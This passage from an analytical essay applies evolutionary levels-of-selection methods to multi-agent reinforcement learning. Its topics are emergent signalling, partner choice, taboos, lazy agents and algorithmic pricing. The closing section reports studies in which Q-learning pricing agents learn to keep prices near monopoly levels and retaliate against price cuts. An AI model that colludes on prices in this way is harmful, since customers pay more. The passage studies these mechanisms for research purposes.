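Okasha gives a larger example with 50 organisms in five groups of ten. Each group leaves 20 offspring, but large organisms take more than their share of the group's resources, so small ones fall from 50% of the population to 29%. Under the Price equation, this 21-percentage-point drop is due entirely to individual selection. Under contextual analysis, individual selection lowers the share of small organisms by 35 points and group selection raises it by 14, because any organism does better among small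 companions.

In 2004, Okasha preferred contextual analysis on balance, even though it allows group selection when no group does better than another, which seems odd. He pointed out that a group's success can mean the average success of its members or the number of new groups it produces. Selection among groups clearly requires groups to differ in success in the second sense. He thought it less obvious that they must differ in the first sense, which is the one both methods use.

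Some of the disagreement is about what "group selection" means. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, quote the philosopher Earnshaw, who distinguishes two meanings. One is that a group's members affect one another's success, and the other is that some groups are more productive than others. In case A, the teams differ in productivity but the agents don't affect each other. When agents compete for credit, they affect each other but the teams don't differ in productivity. Case B has both features. Someone who reports group selection among AI agents should therefore specify which of the two was present.

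Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried to keep the Price equation by defining groups more strictly. On their definition, organisms form a group with respect to a trait only if the trait affects the success of the others. Case A would then have no groups, and so no group selection. Shelton and Michod point out that, on this definition, a tiny effect on others can turn zero group selection into a great deal of it. If a team's share added just 0.01 to payoffs in case A, the three teams would become groups, and the between-team term of about 0.168 would count as group selection. Contextual analysis would assign the group less than 0.002.

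The contextual method also gives strange results when the "individuals" are genes and the "groups" are organisms. In another of Okasha's examples, an organism with two copies of gene A leaves 16 gametes (eggs or sperm), one with A and B leaves 12, and one with two copies of B leaves 8. In the mixed organism, A gets into 8 of the 12 gametes rather than the usual half. Each copy of A therefore gets into 8 gametes and each copy of B into 4, whatever organism they are in. As a result, contextual analysis finds no selection among organisms, although some leave twice as many gametes as others. Okasha concluded that genes in an organism are a poor analogy for organisms in a group, not that contextual analysis is wrong for groups. We could similarly treat an AI agent as a "group" of action tendencies, but a method that suits agents in teams may not suit tendencies in agents.

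### Interacting effects and Thies and Watson's experiment

So far, the effects of an agent's own habit and its team's share on the payoff have been additive. Suppose instead that the habit is using a shared file format, which helps only the agents that use it, and helps them more when more of the team does. An agent that uses the format earns 1 plus the team's share, and an agent that doesn't earns 1. The regression for the three teams now gives $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.5$. But as the team's share goes from 0 to 1, an agent that uses the format gains 1 point and an agent that doesn't gains nothing, so the team's coefficient of 0.5 is only an average. The extra payoff can't be divided between the agent and the team, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. Earnshaw argues that some cases have no determinate answer, and that when individual and group effects interact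 in this way, it may be impossible to separate selection into levels.

Bourrat rejects both methods for soft selection. The Price equation can't detect cross-level byproducts, and he argues that contextual analysis violates the principle that the same cause always produces the same effect. Okasha's five groups show why a single coefficient can be a problem. A large organism leaves 2 more offspring than a small one in the evenly mixed group, but about 4.4 more in the group with nine small members. Bourrat recommends a *hierarchical linear model*, a type of regression common in the social sciences that can let a trait's effect differ between groups. This model describes such data better, but Earnshaw's difficulty remains because researchers still have to assign the interaction somewhere.

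In other work, Bourrat doubts that selection at two levels can act in opposite directions, as it seems to in the soft-selection examples. A group consists of its members, so it can't vary independently of them.

Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, think that researchers have been wrong to look for one method that is always correct. They assume that the effects add up, and compare two ways of writing the same payoff. Leaving out the constant, these are

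$$w=\beta_1 z+\beta_2 Z\qquad\text{and}\qquad w=\beta_1(z-Z)+(\beta_1+\beta_2)Z.$$

Contextual analysis corresponds to the first form, in which a trait helps or harms its bearer by a fixed amount in any group. The Price equation corresponds to the second, in which the trait helps its bearer compete against the rest of its group. The two forms always give the same payoffs, so we cannot choose between them using data on traits and payoffs alone. The choice depends on what causes the payoffs, and Thies and Watson propose an experiment to identify the cause.

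Water striders, insects that live in patches on the surface of streams, illustrate the choice between contextual analysis and the Price equation. Aggressive males mate more often, but females leave patches where the males are very aggressive, which harms every male there. Researchers could remove this patch-wide effect by stopping the females from leaving. If a male's success then depends only on his own aggression, contextual analysis is appropriate. If it still depends on how aggressive his neighbors are, the males are competing for the females in their patch, and the Price equation fits better.

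An AI developer could run a similar experiment more easily. Suppose agents that take extra computing time write better code and get higher payoffs, but a team misses its deadline if too many agents do this. The developer could remove the deadline but keep the limit on total computing time. If an agent's payoff still falls when its teammates take more time, the agents are competing for a limited supply. If it doesn't, taking extra time helps each agent regardless of how much its teammates take.

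Thies and Watson admit that such interventions may not be feasible in a given biological system, and that possibly neither method fits it. The experiment also requires a good guess about how the group affects its members, and a way to block that effect without disturbing anything else. Despite these limits, it is an advantage to ask a causal question instead of a statistical one. Once the developer knows what the deadline and the computing limit each do, it matters less which of them she calls group selection. Kaplan, reviewing Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, similarly thinks that moving from statistics to causes depends more on detailed knowledge of the case than on a better formula.

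### What individual reward, team reward and copying whole teams can favor

An *individual reward* depends only on an agent's own result, so it can favor habits that hurt the team, such as claiming a teammate's credit. It can also favor habits that help the team, but only as a byproduct of helping the agent. Suppose that in a team of two, helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives its teammate 3. A policy-gradient update based on individual reward makes helping rarer, because an agent that helps loses a point whatever its teammate does. If both agents receive the team's average instead, each act of helping raises their rewards by $(3-1)/2=1$, so the update makes helping more common.

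Copying can produce a third result. Suppose the habit in the three teams from before is helping. The two helpers in team 1 earn 4 each, the helper in team 2 earns 1 while its partner earns 5, and the agents in team 3 earn 2 each.

| Loop | Effect on helping |
|---|---|
| Policy-gradient update, individual reward | Rarer |
| Policy-gradient update, team reward | More common |
| Copying agents by individual payoff | Stays at 50% |
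| Copying whole teams by total payoff | Rises from 50% to about 61% |

When the program copies individual agents, the advantage of teams with more helpers exactly cancels the helper's disadvantage inside team 2. The between-team term is 1/3 and the within-team term is $-1/3$. This balance depends on two of the three helpers being in the same team. If the program reassigned agents to teams at random before each round, helpers and non-helpers would receive the same amount of help on average, and helpers would become less common because they also lose something by helping. When the program copies whole teams, only the team's total counts, so the non-helper's advantage over its partner makes no difference.

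Copying whole teams can also favor an arrangement that no single agent has. Suppose a team scores 2 if it has a planner and a coder, and 1 if it has two planners or two coders. If the population starts with one team of each kind, the covariance between the share of planners and the score is zero, so neither method detects selection on the share of planners. If the program copies whole teams in proportion to their scores, mixed teams grow from a third of the population to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. If it copies agents in proportion to their teams' scores and pairs them at random, planners remain at 50% and only about half of the teams are mixed in each round. Team copying keeps planners and coders together, while random pairing separates many of them. To detect the advantage of mixed teams, the developer has to record whether each team has both roles, not only how many planners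 it has.

When teams are copied in this way, a team's success is the number of copies it leaves, which is Okasha's second meaning of group success. The two-level Price equation as used here and contextual analysis don't measure this, because both track the frequency of agents rather than teams. The developer can instead use the simpler, single-level covariance with teams as the bearers, but team-level traits can then hitchhike.

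### Why team reward does not show selection for a collective pattern

Under a team reward, no agent can gain an advantage over its teammates. Biologists call a similar situation *repression of competition*. Okasha and Paternotte show that the within-group term of the Price equation is then zero for every trait. The equation therefore attributes all selection under a team reward to the group level, including selection of habits that do nothing for cooperation.

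Contextual analysis also has this problem. Suppose the developer in case A splits each team's total payoff equally among its agents. The agents in team 2, which earned 2 and 1, now receive 1.5 each, and case A has turned into case B. The habit still works by improving the results of the agent that has it, but contextual analysis now assigns the whole change to the team. An agent's reward does now depend on its team, but because of the scoring rule, not because the agents do anything together.

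Training agents on a team reward selects for individual habits that raise the team's score, but not necessarily for the patterns the agents form collectively. Suppose the reward makes every agent more likely to check files for errors, and as a result three agents check each file. If the first check catches nearly every error, the other two add almost nothing, and the triple checking is a byproduct of each agent's tendency to check.

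In systems like Avalon-M1, where all the agents run on the same weights, the regression can't separate an agent's tendencies from its team's. For groups of identical organisms, Okasha and Paternotte suggest asking what would happen if some members were different. A developer can test this by running one of the eight agents on weights from an earlier checkpoint. She would have to compare the quality of each agent's own work, because a team reward gives all the agents the same score. If only the altered agent's work gets worse, the benefit of the newer weights is mostly individual. If its teammates' work gets worse too, at least some of the benefit depends on how the agents work together.

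Shelton and Michod use a different comparison for colonies of algae, whose cells are also nearly identical. They ask how well a cell from the colony would do by itself, and assume that only selection on groups can produce traits that make a cell worse off alone. A developer could give an agent from the team a task to do alone. If training has made it worse at this, perhaps because it waits for replies that never come, that is some evidence that training adapted it to working in a team. But Shelton and Michod's assumption rules out traits that arise by chance or because they are linked to selected traits, and both kinds are common in neural networks.

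A more direct test for the triple checks is to assign the files so that no two agents can check the same one, then retrain the team from scratch. If checking becomes just as common and the team scores just as well, training selected for checking, and the repetition was a by-product.

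## Signals, cooperation and idle agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Researchers have trained groups of agents that signal, cooperate, punish rule-breakers or leave the work to a teammate. Four studies from 2017 to 2022 describe these behaviors in enough detail to ask which ones spread because of their own effects. The agents were small networks playing simple games, far less capable than current systems, but the experimenters could change one part of the training and repeat the experiment. The papers report the agents' behavior and rewards, but working out what there was selection for usually takes a further step.

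### Messages that listeners ignored

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, used REINFORCE to train pairs of agents on a short game. Both agents see a table of payoffs, each sends the other one symbol, and then they act at the same time. Sending a symbol doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. Each agent's payoff depends on both actions, and their interests only partly overlap.

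An agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages are statistically related to what it sees or does. It shows *positive listening* if other agents' messages change its behavior. Lowe and colleagues found that most measures of communication in use at the time detected only signaling.

When the payoff table stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When each round had a new random table, their messages began to predict their next actions. The measure for this was *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its action $a$:

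$$\mathrm{SC}=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

The measure is zero if knowing the message doesn't help to predict the action. With two equally common actions, it can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The trained agents reached about 0.20, while random messages scored almost zero.

This looks like communication, but the listeners took almost no notice. Lowe and colleagues changed the message while leaving the payoff table alone, and measured how far the other agent's action probabilities moved. The effect was at or very near its minimum in 89% of games with two actions, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight. They also retrained the agents in three altered setups:

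| Setup | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.43 |
| Random symbol delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

In the second row, the listener received a random symbol instead of the one the sender chose, so the sender's choice could not affect anyone's reward. The sender's messages still predicted its actions as well as before, so their effect on the listener can't explain why they became informative.

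An agent's messages can carry information about its actions even if nobody has taught it to signal. In the normal setup, the layers that process the payoff table feed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. To choose actions well, the network has to distinguish tables that call for different actions. It has done so by the last shared layer, which the message output also reads. Suppose a value in that layer is $+1$ when the agent is about to take action A and $-1$ when it is about to take B. If an untrained message output happens to give this value a weight of 0.8, the agent sends the first of two symbols 69% of the time before A and 31% of the time before B.

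Lowe and colleagues call the link between messages and actions a byproduct of optimization. More specifically, it is a spandrel, because it follows from the shared layers and nearly disappears when each output has its own network. Training selected for separating tables by the best action, and informative messages came with that, as a heart's thump comes with its pumping. Agents with separate networks earned about as much, so the signaling wasn't helping anyone.

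The listeners didn't use the information in the messages, probably because each agent could already see both agents' payoffs. When Lowe and colleagues trained a network to predict the other agent's action, removing the message hardly reduced the network's accuracy. If only the sender could see part of the payoff table, its accidental signals would be useful to listeners, who might learn to read them. Training could then favor the signals for their effect, which would make them a co-opted byproduct. Lowe and colleagues did not test this.

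Accidental signals could matter because communication is hard to start. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved robots, explains that agents gain nothing from signalling until others react to signals, or from reacting until others signal. A population can therefore remain silent even if communication would benefit everyone. An accidentally informative message gives listeners something to respond to before anyone has an incentive to send it. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) uses a mathematical model to derive conditions under which signals become tied to meanings, both when agents learn from feedback and when there is none.

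The selection loop also affects how communication evolves. The robot study reviews earlier work in which foraging robots evolved communication quickly when the robots in a colony were related or when selection acted on whole colonies. Other experiments it reviews began with identical conditions but produced different signaling strategies, so the form of even a useful signal may be due to chance.

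It is uncertain how often trained agents send messages that no other agent acts on. Lowe and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different learning algorithm and agents that remembered the previous five rounds. They think it could occur wherever actions and messages share network layers, but they do not claim it is common. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, adopts their distinction between signaling and listening and warns that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages.

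Tests of usefulness can also miss useful signals. In *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025), groups of simulated creatures live among bricks and towers and can use various signals. Enabling just one type of signal usually changed a group's score by 4% or less, although the commands to go to the friendly tower and to drop a brick each raised it by 9%. Groups with more types of signals still had an advantage. A developer who tested each signal separately might dismiss most of them as byproducts, even though they help in combination.

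### Cooperation when agents choose their partners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) uses payoffs of 3 points each for two cooperators and 1 each for two defectors. If only one player defects, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. In a single game, defecting therefore earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever its partner does.

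In each round, every agent picks a partner, who can't refuse, and plays one game with it. Each agent sees the last move every other agent made. One network chooses partners and another chooses whether to cooperate. Both learn by *Q-learning*, which estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Agents earn points only from their own games, with no extra reward for helping the group or choosing partners well.

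Under random matching, the agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose partners, they eventually learned to cooperate, on average across 14 runs of the simulation. At first nearly all of them defected, because they hadn't learned to tell partners apart. By about 2,500 episodes they were picking partners with a cooperative record and exploiting them. Exploitation fell steeply from about 5,000 episodes. By 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. The population had mostly settled by 15,000.

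The payoffs help to explain this sequence. An agent gives up 1 point now by cooperating, but this may lead another agent to choose it as a partner later. If both agents cooperate in that extra game, the chosen agent gains 3 points. If the other agent defects, a cooperator gains nothing. A record of cooperation therefore benefits an agent only once some of the agents that look for cooperators have stopped exploiting them.

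The comparison with random matching is good evidence for this loop. Both populations had the same payoffs and the same selfish learning rule, but only partner choice let an agent's record affect who played with it. Cooperation appears to have been selected for because it attracted partners. However, partner choice gives cooperators more games and also lets them meet more cooperators when they choose. An experimenter could separate these effects by matching agents with similar records while giving everyone the same number of games. If cooperation still developed, it would not depend on the extra games.

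Agents that explored more, by choosing random actions more often, went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. Agents that explored too little failed to reach the cooperative stage even in twice as many episodes, presumably because they rarely tried cooperating when it would have been rewarded.

Most agents ended up playing *tit-for-tat* rather than cooperating unconditionally. Here, tit-for-tat means copying whatever the partner did in its last game, even if that game was with someone else. In the example runs that Anastassacos and colleagues plot, agents that always cooperated earned more at some stages. An agent punishes a defector by defecting, which makes others less likely to choose it as a partner. An unconditional cooperator avoids this and still benefits when others punish defectors.

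The unit of selection may explain why tit-for-tat spread even though it earned less. A Q-learner strengthens its own actions in particular situations and cannot copy a higher-earning neighbor. Against an agent that always defects, it earns 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating, and it can learn this regardless of what other agents earn. A program that copied the top earners when unconditional cooperators did best would have spread those instead, and might have made the population easy to exploit again.

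Tit-for-tat also protects other agents by making exploitation less profitable, and Anastassacos and colleagues argue that cooperation would not have emerged without it. This does not show that training selected for the protection. The extra point from defecting against a defector may be enough to explain the retaliation. To test this, an experimenter could freeze the exploiters' weights so that they cannot learn from retaliation. If the remaining agents still learned to retaliate, the effect of retaliation on what exploiters learn would not be needed to explain why.

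Cooperation greatly raised the society's total score, since a pair earns 6 points when both agents cooperate and only 2 when both defect. But each run had a single population, and no program copied populations that scored well. The only feedback loop ran through individual agents' rewards, so the higher total looks like a cross-level byproduct.

Someone could object that the pairs are groups. An agent's payoff in one game is

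$$w = 1 - z + 3z',$$

where $z$ is 1 if the agent cooperates and $z'$ is 1 if its partner does. If half the population cooperates and pairs form at random, cooperators average 1.5 points a game and defectors 2.5. If cooperators meet only cooperators, the averages are 3 and 1. Partner choice moves variation from within pairs to between them, and on Sober and Wilson's definition of a group, the benefits of pairing well would count as group selection. Contextual analysis would also find an effect of the partner's behavior. The experiment can't decide between these descriptions, because they agree about the payoffs and about what the learning rule did with them. What it does exclude is that training favored cooperation by comparing one society with another.

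### A taboo on a harmless berry

Many human societies enforce rules with no obvious use, such as rules about what men may wear on their heads, which some researchers call *silly rules*. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports that a silly rule can help a population of learning agents. This result might suggest a functional explanation, in which groups have silly rules because the rules help them.

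The agents move around a grid and earn 4 points for each berry they eat. Berries of one color are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, when it cuts the value of further berries to 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so the *credit-assignment problem* of working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss is severe.

Agents can also fire a beam at each other. An agent loses 20 points when it fires, and the agent it hits loses 35. In some conditions, an agent that eats a taboo berry appears to the others in a different color, and any agent that then hits it with the beam gains a net 15 points. The experimenters compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

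*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier version of the experiment in detail. In that version, populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, agents first became better at hitting rule-breakers and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. A second taboo gave them more early practice at hitting rule-breakers, because an agent that eats at random from 24 berry colors breaks a taboo about 8% of the time when there are two taboos and about 4% when there is one. Populations with both taboos later avoided the poison better and, unlike some populations with one taboo, didn't go back to firing at innocent agents.

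Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. Spotting and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill for every taboo, but agents must learn to avoid each berry separately. Practice in enforcing the taboo on the harmless berry therefore carries over to the poisonous one. In the 2020 results, the second taboo tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, with more berry colors or a longer delay, although the pattern was not regular.

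This benefit did not produce the rule or keep it in place. The experimenters wrote the taboos into the environment, and each population kept them throughout training whether they helped or not. The 2020 version acknowledges this limitation, but it also offers its result as an explanation of why arbitrary taboos may appear and persist. The experiment does not meet Elster's fifth condition. For the benefit to explain the rule, populations that did badly would have to be able to drop it, or those that did well would have to pass it on.

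What training did favor was individual behavior. An agent learned to hit marked agents because this earned 15 points, although each hit cost the group 20 points overall. It learned to avoid taboo berries because eating them led to punishment. Even the avoidance of poison seems to have spread mainly for this reason, since agents without a taboo failed to learn it from the poison alone. The improvement in the group's health was a byproduct of agents collecting bounties and dodging beams, at least as far as the loop was concerned. (The experimenters, of course, may have chosen the first taboo because they knew that the berry was poisonous.)

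In the 2020 version, the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. A program that compared whole groups at that point might have kept the taboo, but a comparison at the end would have given little reason to keep it.

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, built a model that does include such a loop. A norm is a table that sets how much an agent in one role must reward or punish an agent in another. Agents choose roles for their own gain, and some roles the group needs pay poorly. The program alters the table at random, lets the agents learn under the new version, and keeps it if its fitness is higher than before. The fitness of a norm $S$ is

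$$F(S)=R-\lambda\lVert S\rVert_0,$$

where $R$ is the average payoff in the group, $\lVert S\rVert_0$ is the number of rules in the table, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. The norms that evolved paid agents to take on useful roles.

Here a rule's effect on the group does help explain why the rule is there. A useless rule could still hitchhike with a useful one when the program changes several rules together, but the penalty works against it. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a silly rule that raises the average payoff by 0.3 through extra practice would not survive. Yaman and colleagues interpret their procedure as selection among groups, though the model contains only one group, which compares its current norm with one alternative at a time. The agents also cannot choose whether to enforce the norm, so the model leaves out the skill that Köster's agents had to learn.

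Useless rules may also last. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that conventional patterns of approval and disapproval can spread and stabilize behavior. If everyone disapproves of eating a certain berry, each person has a reason to avoid it, and the taboo can last whether or not it helps the group. But an earlier simulation that Köster and colleagues describe suggests that silly rules may help groups. Silly rules that impose little burden let members see whether their group still enforces its rules, and groups that had them were better at keeping their members after a loss of confidence. If groups that kept more members also passed on their rules, this could complete the missing loop.

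More recent work on language models instead uses silly rules to test whether an agent can learn a rule that already exists. *Reading the Room* (2026) treats silly rules as essential to a stable system of norms and finds that models have particular difficulty learning them from observation alone. *NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in a community with a hidden norm, one of 50 deliberately arbitrary ones. Such tests can't show why a community would have acquired the rule.

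### Teammates that stop contributing

Under a team reward, an agent that does nothing gets the same reward as its teammates. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues found that some of their two-agent teams ended up with one active agent and one "lazy" one. This was a particular problem when a single learner controlled both agents. Each agent had eight possible actions, so the learner had to choose among 64 combinations at every step.

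The agents received no penalty for moving, so laziness here does not mean saving effort. Sunehag and colleagues explain it by the order in which the agents learn. One agent becomes useful first. When the second explores, it gets in the first one's way and lowers the team's score, so training discourages the second agent from exploring. They compare this to a soccer team that learns from the number of goals it scores, in which the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

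Suppose the better player scores from 30% of shots and the weaker one from 10%, and that the weaker player's passes reach the better one 80% of the time. Passing then leads to a goal 24% of the time, more than twice as often as shooting. The update favors passing, which is the better choice at that point. But a player that never shoots never gets better at shooting, and a team with two good scorers might have won more. To become that team, the players would first have to get worse results while the weaker one learned to shoot, much as a lineage in evolution may have to pass through a harmful intermediate form to reach a better one.

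Team reward can also leave an agent idle when its help would increase the reward. Suppose that helping adds 0.1 to the reward, while a teammate's unrelated successes and failures make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 1. The agent then needs roughly 800 runs with help and 800 without it for the estimated benefit to be twice its standard error. With sixteen such teammates, varying independently, the standard deviation rises to 4 and the agent needs about 12,800 runs of each kind. Sunehag and colleagues also note that as a team grows, most of the rewards an agent receives have nothing to do with its own actions.

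Whether training favored idleness, tolerated it or failed to correct it depends on what happens to the reward when the idle agent starts to take part:

| Team reward when the idle agent takes part | What training does about idleness |
|---|---|
| Falls | Favors it |
| Stays the same | Tolerates it, so idleness can drift |
| Rises, but by little compared with the noise | May fail to correct it |

Sunehag and colleagues' account of the lazy agent belongs in the first row. In Sober's terms, there was selection for staying out of the way. His definition compares a trait with the alternatives present in the population, and here the alternative was clumsy interference rather than skilled help. Selection can therefore favor idleness in a team that would do better if both agents were competent. However, the paper does not report forcing a lazy agent to act and measuring the result, so this classification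 depends on the paper's explanation being correct.

One remedy for poor credit assignment is a *difference reward*, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had done something else:

$$D_i=R(a_i,a_{-i})-R(c_i,a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a default action such as standing still. This is close to the causal comparison behind *selection for*, but the developer has to know or simulate what would have happened under the default. Sunehag and colleagues note that this is often impractical.

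Their own method, *value decomposition*, learns how to divide the credit from the team reward alone. A *Q-function* estimates the future reward that follows an action. The method assumes that the team's Q-function is approximately a sum, with one term for each agent:

$$Q(h^1,\dots,h^d,a^1,\dots,a^d)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{d}\tilde Q_i(h^i,a^i).$$

The term $\tilde Q_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s action $a^i$ and its history $h^i$ of observations and actions. Training compares the sum of these terms with the rewards the team receives and passes the error back to every term. After training, each agent can act alone by choosing the action with the highest value in its own term, and together these choices also give the highest sum.

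Suppose the team earns 5 points when the first agent delivers an object, 3 when the second picks one up, and 8 when both happen. A sum fits these rewards if delivering is worth 5 to the first agent and picking up is worth 3 to the second, so each term comes to reflect one agent's contribution without anyone telling the program who earned what. The method closely resembles the partial regression for correlated traits and has a similar weakness. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the credit as depending on how well an agent's state and action *predict* the team's return. If the two agents always acted together, many divisions of the 8 points would fit equally well, and an agent that did nothing useful could receive part of the credit. Random exploration helps by making the agents act separately some of the time.

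A sum also can't represent some kinds of teamwork. Suppose two agents earn 1 point if they go through the same door and nothing otherwise, and each tries both doors equally often. Either door then earns each agent 0.5 on average, so the sum doesn't favor either one. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes several later, less restrictive methods that aim for the same consistency between each agent's best action and the team's. One of them, QMIX, requires only that a higher value for one agent never lowers the value for the team.

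Sunehag and colleagues tested nine designs on seven versions of three simple games, with ten runs of each. Designs that gave each agent its own value term clearly did better on average than both single controllers and agents that learned separately from the team reward. All the designs received a team reward, so whether agents become idle also depends on how the program turns that reward into updates.

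But better credit didn't always prevent idleness. In a game called Fetch, two agents carry objects back from the far side of a map, and in one version they share a single corridor. In that version, a team with value decomposition still had a lazy agent unless the two agents also shared their weights. A clumsy second agent that blocks the corridor lowers the team's reward, so accurate credit or a difference reward would also discourage it. Sharing weights avoids this problem because the second agent can do whatever the first one learns, and may never go through a long clumsy period. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it separately.

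An agent can also help its team by holding back. In the game Checkers, the team gets 10 points when one agent eats an apple and only 1 when the other does. The team forgoes 9 points for each apple the second agent eats, so that agent should leave the apples and clear the lemons blocking its teammate's path. An observer who counted apples would call it lazy. Sharing weights between the agents helped in Fetch but caused problems here, because an apple's value depends so much on which agent eats it.

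## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

When sellers cooperate, their customers usually pay more. Economists have found that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating or being told to cooperate. They disagree about why, and much of the argument is about a short price war that breaks out when one program charges less.

### A simulated market with two sellers

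Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. In every period, both choose a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of customers who buy from the first is

$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

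Each unit costs 1, so the first seller's profit is $(p_1-1)q_1$.

The *competitive price* is about 1.47. If both sellers charge it, each earns about 0.22, and neither could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The *monopoly price*, about 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximize their total profit. At that price, each firm earns about 0.34. If one seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.65, it would earn about 0.41 in that period and its rival would earn 0.19. The market is therefore like a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two actions. Keeping the price high can be more profitable than cutting it only if the cut would affect what the rival charges later.

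The sellers' prices come from Q-learning agents. Each agent has a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for charging price $a$ in state $s$, where the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. When an agent charges $a$ in state $s$, earns a profit of $\pi$ and arrives in state $s'$, one entry changes:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

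The new value is a weighted average of the old value and the term in brackets, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted best value available in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the bracketed term, and the discount factor $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts.

Suppose that the learning rate is $\alpha=0.15$, the discount factor is $\delta=0.95$, and an agent's entry for cutting its price is 6, the value of a steady profit of 0.30. The agent cuts its price and earns 0.41. If the highest entry in the next state is also 6, the entry for cutting rises to about 6.02. But if the rival tends to respond with low prices, the highest entry in that state may be only 5.8, and the entry for cutting falls to about 5.99. Retaliation can therefore make price cuts less common even though every cut raises profit at first.

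The agents begin by choosing prices at random and do so less often as time passes. In the main experiment, the chance that an agent chooses its price at random is about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

### Calvano and colleagues' price war

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and nearly all settled on stable behavior. They measured the *profit gain*, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The profit gain averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In the main experiment it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per firm.

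They count high prices as *collusion* only if the sellers also reward high prices and punish low ones, so that neither gains by undercutting the other. To look for punishment, they forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their tables. When both had been charging 1.78, the other agent cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the agent that made it 3–4% of its discounted profits.

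Agents without memory can't react to a rival's price cut, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. The profit gain also shrank when agents gave less weight to the future, falling to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the patient agents with memory had learned something more sophisticated.

In Sober's terms, the retaliation explanation is that training selected for high prices because charging them avoids retaliation, and for retaliation because it keeps the rival's prices high. The competing explanation is that both behaviors result from the way the program learns.

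The claim about high prices could be true even if the claim about retaliation is false. Suppose agent A cuts its price and agent B retaliates with a low price. A's estimate for cutting falls, so B's retaliation helps explain why A charges high prices. B's table holds estimates for retaliating and for letting the cut pass. Retaliating may have the higher estimate because B keeps more customers in that period, or because the pair's habits then bring prices back up sooner. A's restraint in later periods hardly affects the comparison, since B benefits from it once prices are high again, whether or not it retaliated this time. Training may therefore favor retaliation for reasons other than deterring price cuts. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, similarly says that immediate profit, rather than stabilizing the cartel, seems to drive the learned "punishment" in one pricing experiment.

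### High prices without punishment

According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a later paper by Calvano's group calls collusion *genuine* if a system of rewards and punishments sustains it, and *spurious* if the algorithms merely fail to learn that undercutting would be profitable.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, showed how much prices can depend on the learning rule. In *asynchronous* learning, an agent learns only about the price it charged, while in *synchronous* learning it also works out what every other price would have earned. When the agents gave no weight to future profits, synchronous learning led to competitive prices, but asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level. Later retaliation can't deter an agent that ignores the future, so deterrence does not explain those high prices.

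*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a mechanism called *spontaneous coupling*, in which the agents' estimates move together because each agent's rewards depend on what the other does. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), this produces alternating phases of cooperation and defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma with moderate exploration.

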